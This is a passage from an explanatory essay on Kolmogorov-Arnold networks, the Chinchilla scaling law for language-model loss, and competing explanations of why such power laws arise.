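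Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang compared KANs with ordinary networks in *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (2024), giving both the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. KANs were better at fitting formulas, but ordinary networks were generally better at the other tasks, including recognising images, classifying text and processing sound. Ordinary networks given similar flexible curves as activation functions fitted formulas as well as KANs or better, which suggests that the KANs' advantage came mostly from the curves. The same change helped little on the other tasks.

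Later KAN designs have narrowed the gap. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer* (2024), Xingyi Yang and Xinchao Wang replaced the ordinary layers of an image transformer with a modified KAN and raised its accuracy on ImageNet by about three percentage points. Groups of connections in their version share one curve, which makes the network faster. Nobody has extracted a formula for recognising dogs from it, and there is little reason to expect one, because a network with many thousands of curves is unreadable even if each curve is easy to read. So KANs mostly help when there is a short formula behind the data.

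### A short law for the average error

There is one short formula about language models that works very well, but it describes how good they are on average. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the average loss closely follows

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. They estimated $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. For their largest model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because even a perfect model can't know what a writer will say next.

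The form of the law has held up better than its constants. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to data reconstructed from the original graphs and got 1.82 for $E$ and 0.37 for $\beta$. The two versions differ by only about 2 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model, but they would differ more for much larger models. The constants also depend on the text and the training method, so they are more like the constants in the cloud equation than Newton's $G$.

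Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for the law. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan suggested in 2020 that a network divides the data into small patches and treats the function as nearly straight within each one. If the data vary in $d$ independent directions, $N$ patches are each about $N^{-1/d}$ wide. When a straight piece approximates a smooth curve, the error is proportional to the square of the piece's width, so the squared error shrinks as $N^{-4/d}$, which is a power law.

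Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed another in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, the most often needed ones first, and that the $k$-th piece is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. After the first $n$ pieces, the error from all the missing ones is proportional to

$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

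With $\alpha=0.34$, a network that has learned ten times as many pieces still makes 46 per cent as much avoidable error as before. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that the world is full of separate facts, since the law is smooth only because there are so many facts to learn.

Superposition may also contribute. In 2025 Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore showed that when a small network represents many more features than it has dimensions, the interference among the features is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. They found a similar pattern in real language models. All three explanations predict a power law, so the formula's good fit is not evidence for one over the others.

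Formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and amount of data don't describe how the model arrives at a particular answer. A loss of 1.94 is an average over a huge number of tokens, some of which are nearly certain and some of which the model gets badly wrong. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature without following each molecule because the molecules are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording object to hopes for a similar description of brains or networks, because each cell in a brain may be different and depend on everything that has happened to it. What a language model has learned also depends on its particular training, so two models with the same size, amount of data and loss can have learned different facts. The formulas can't predict which of them will name John as the author of the fourth Gospel.
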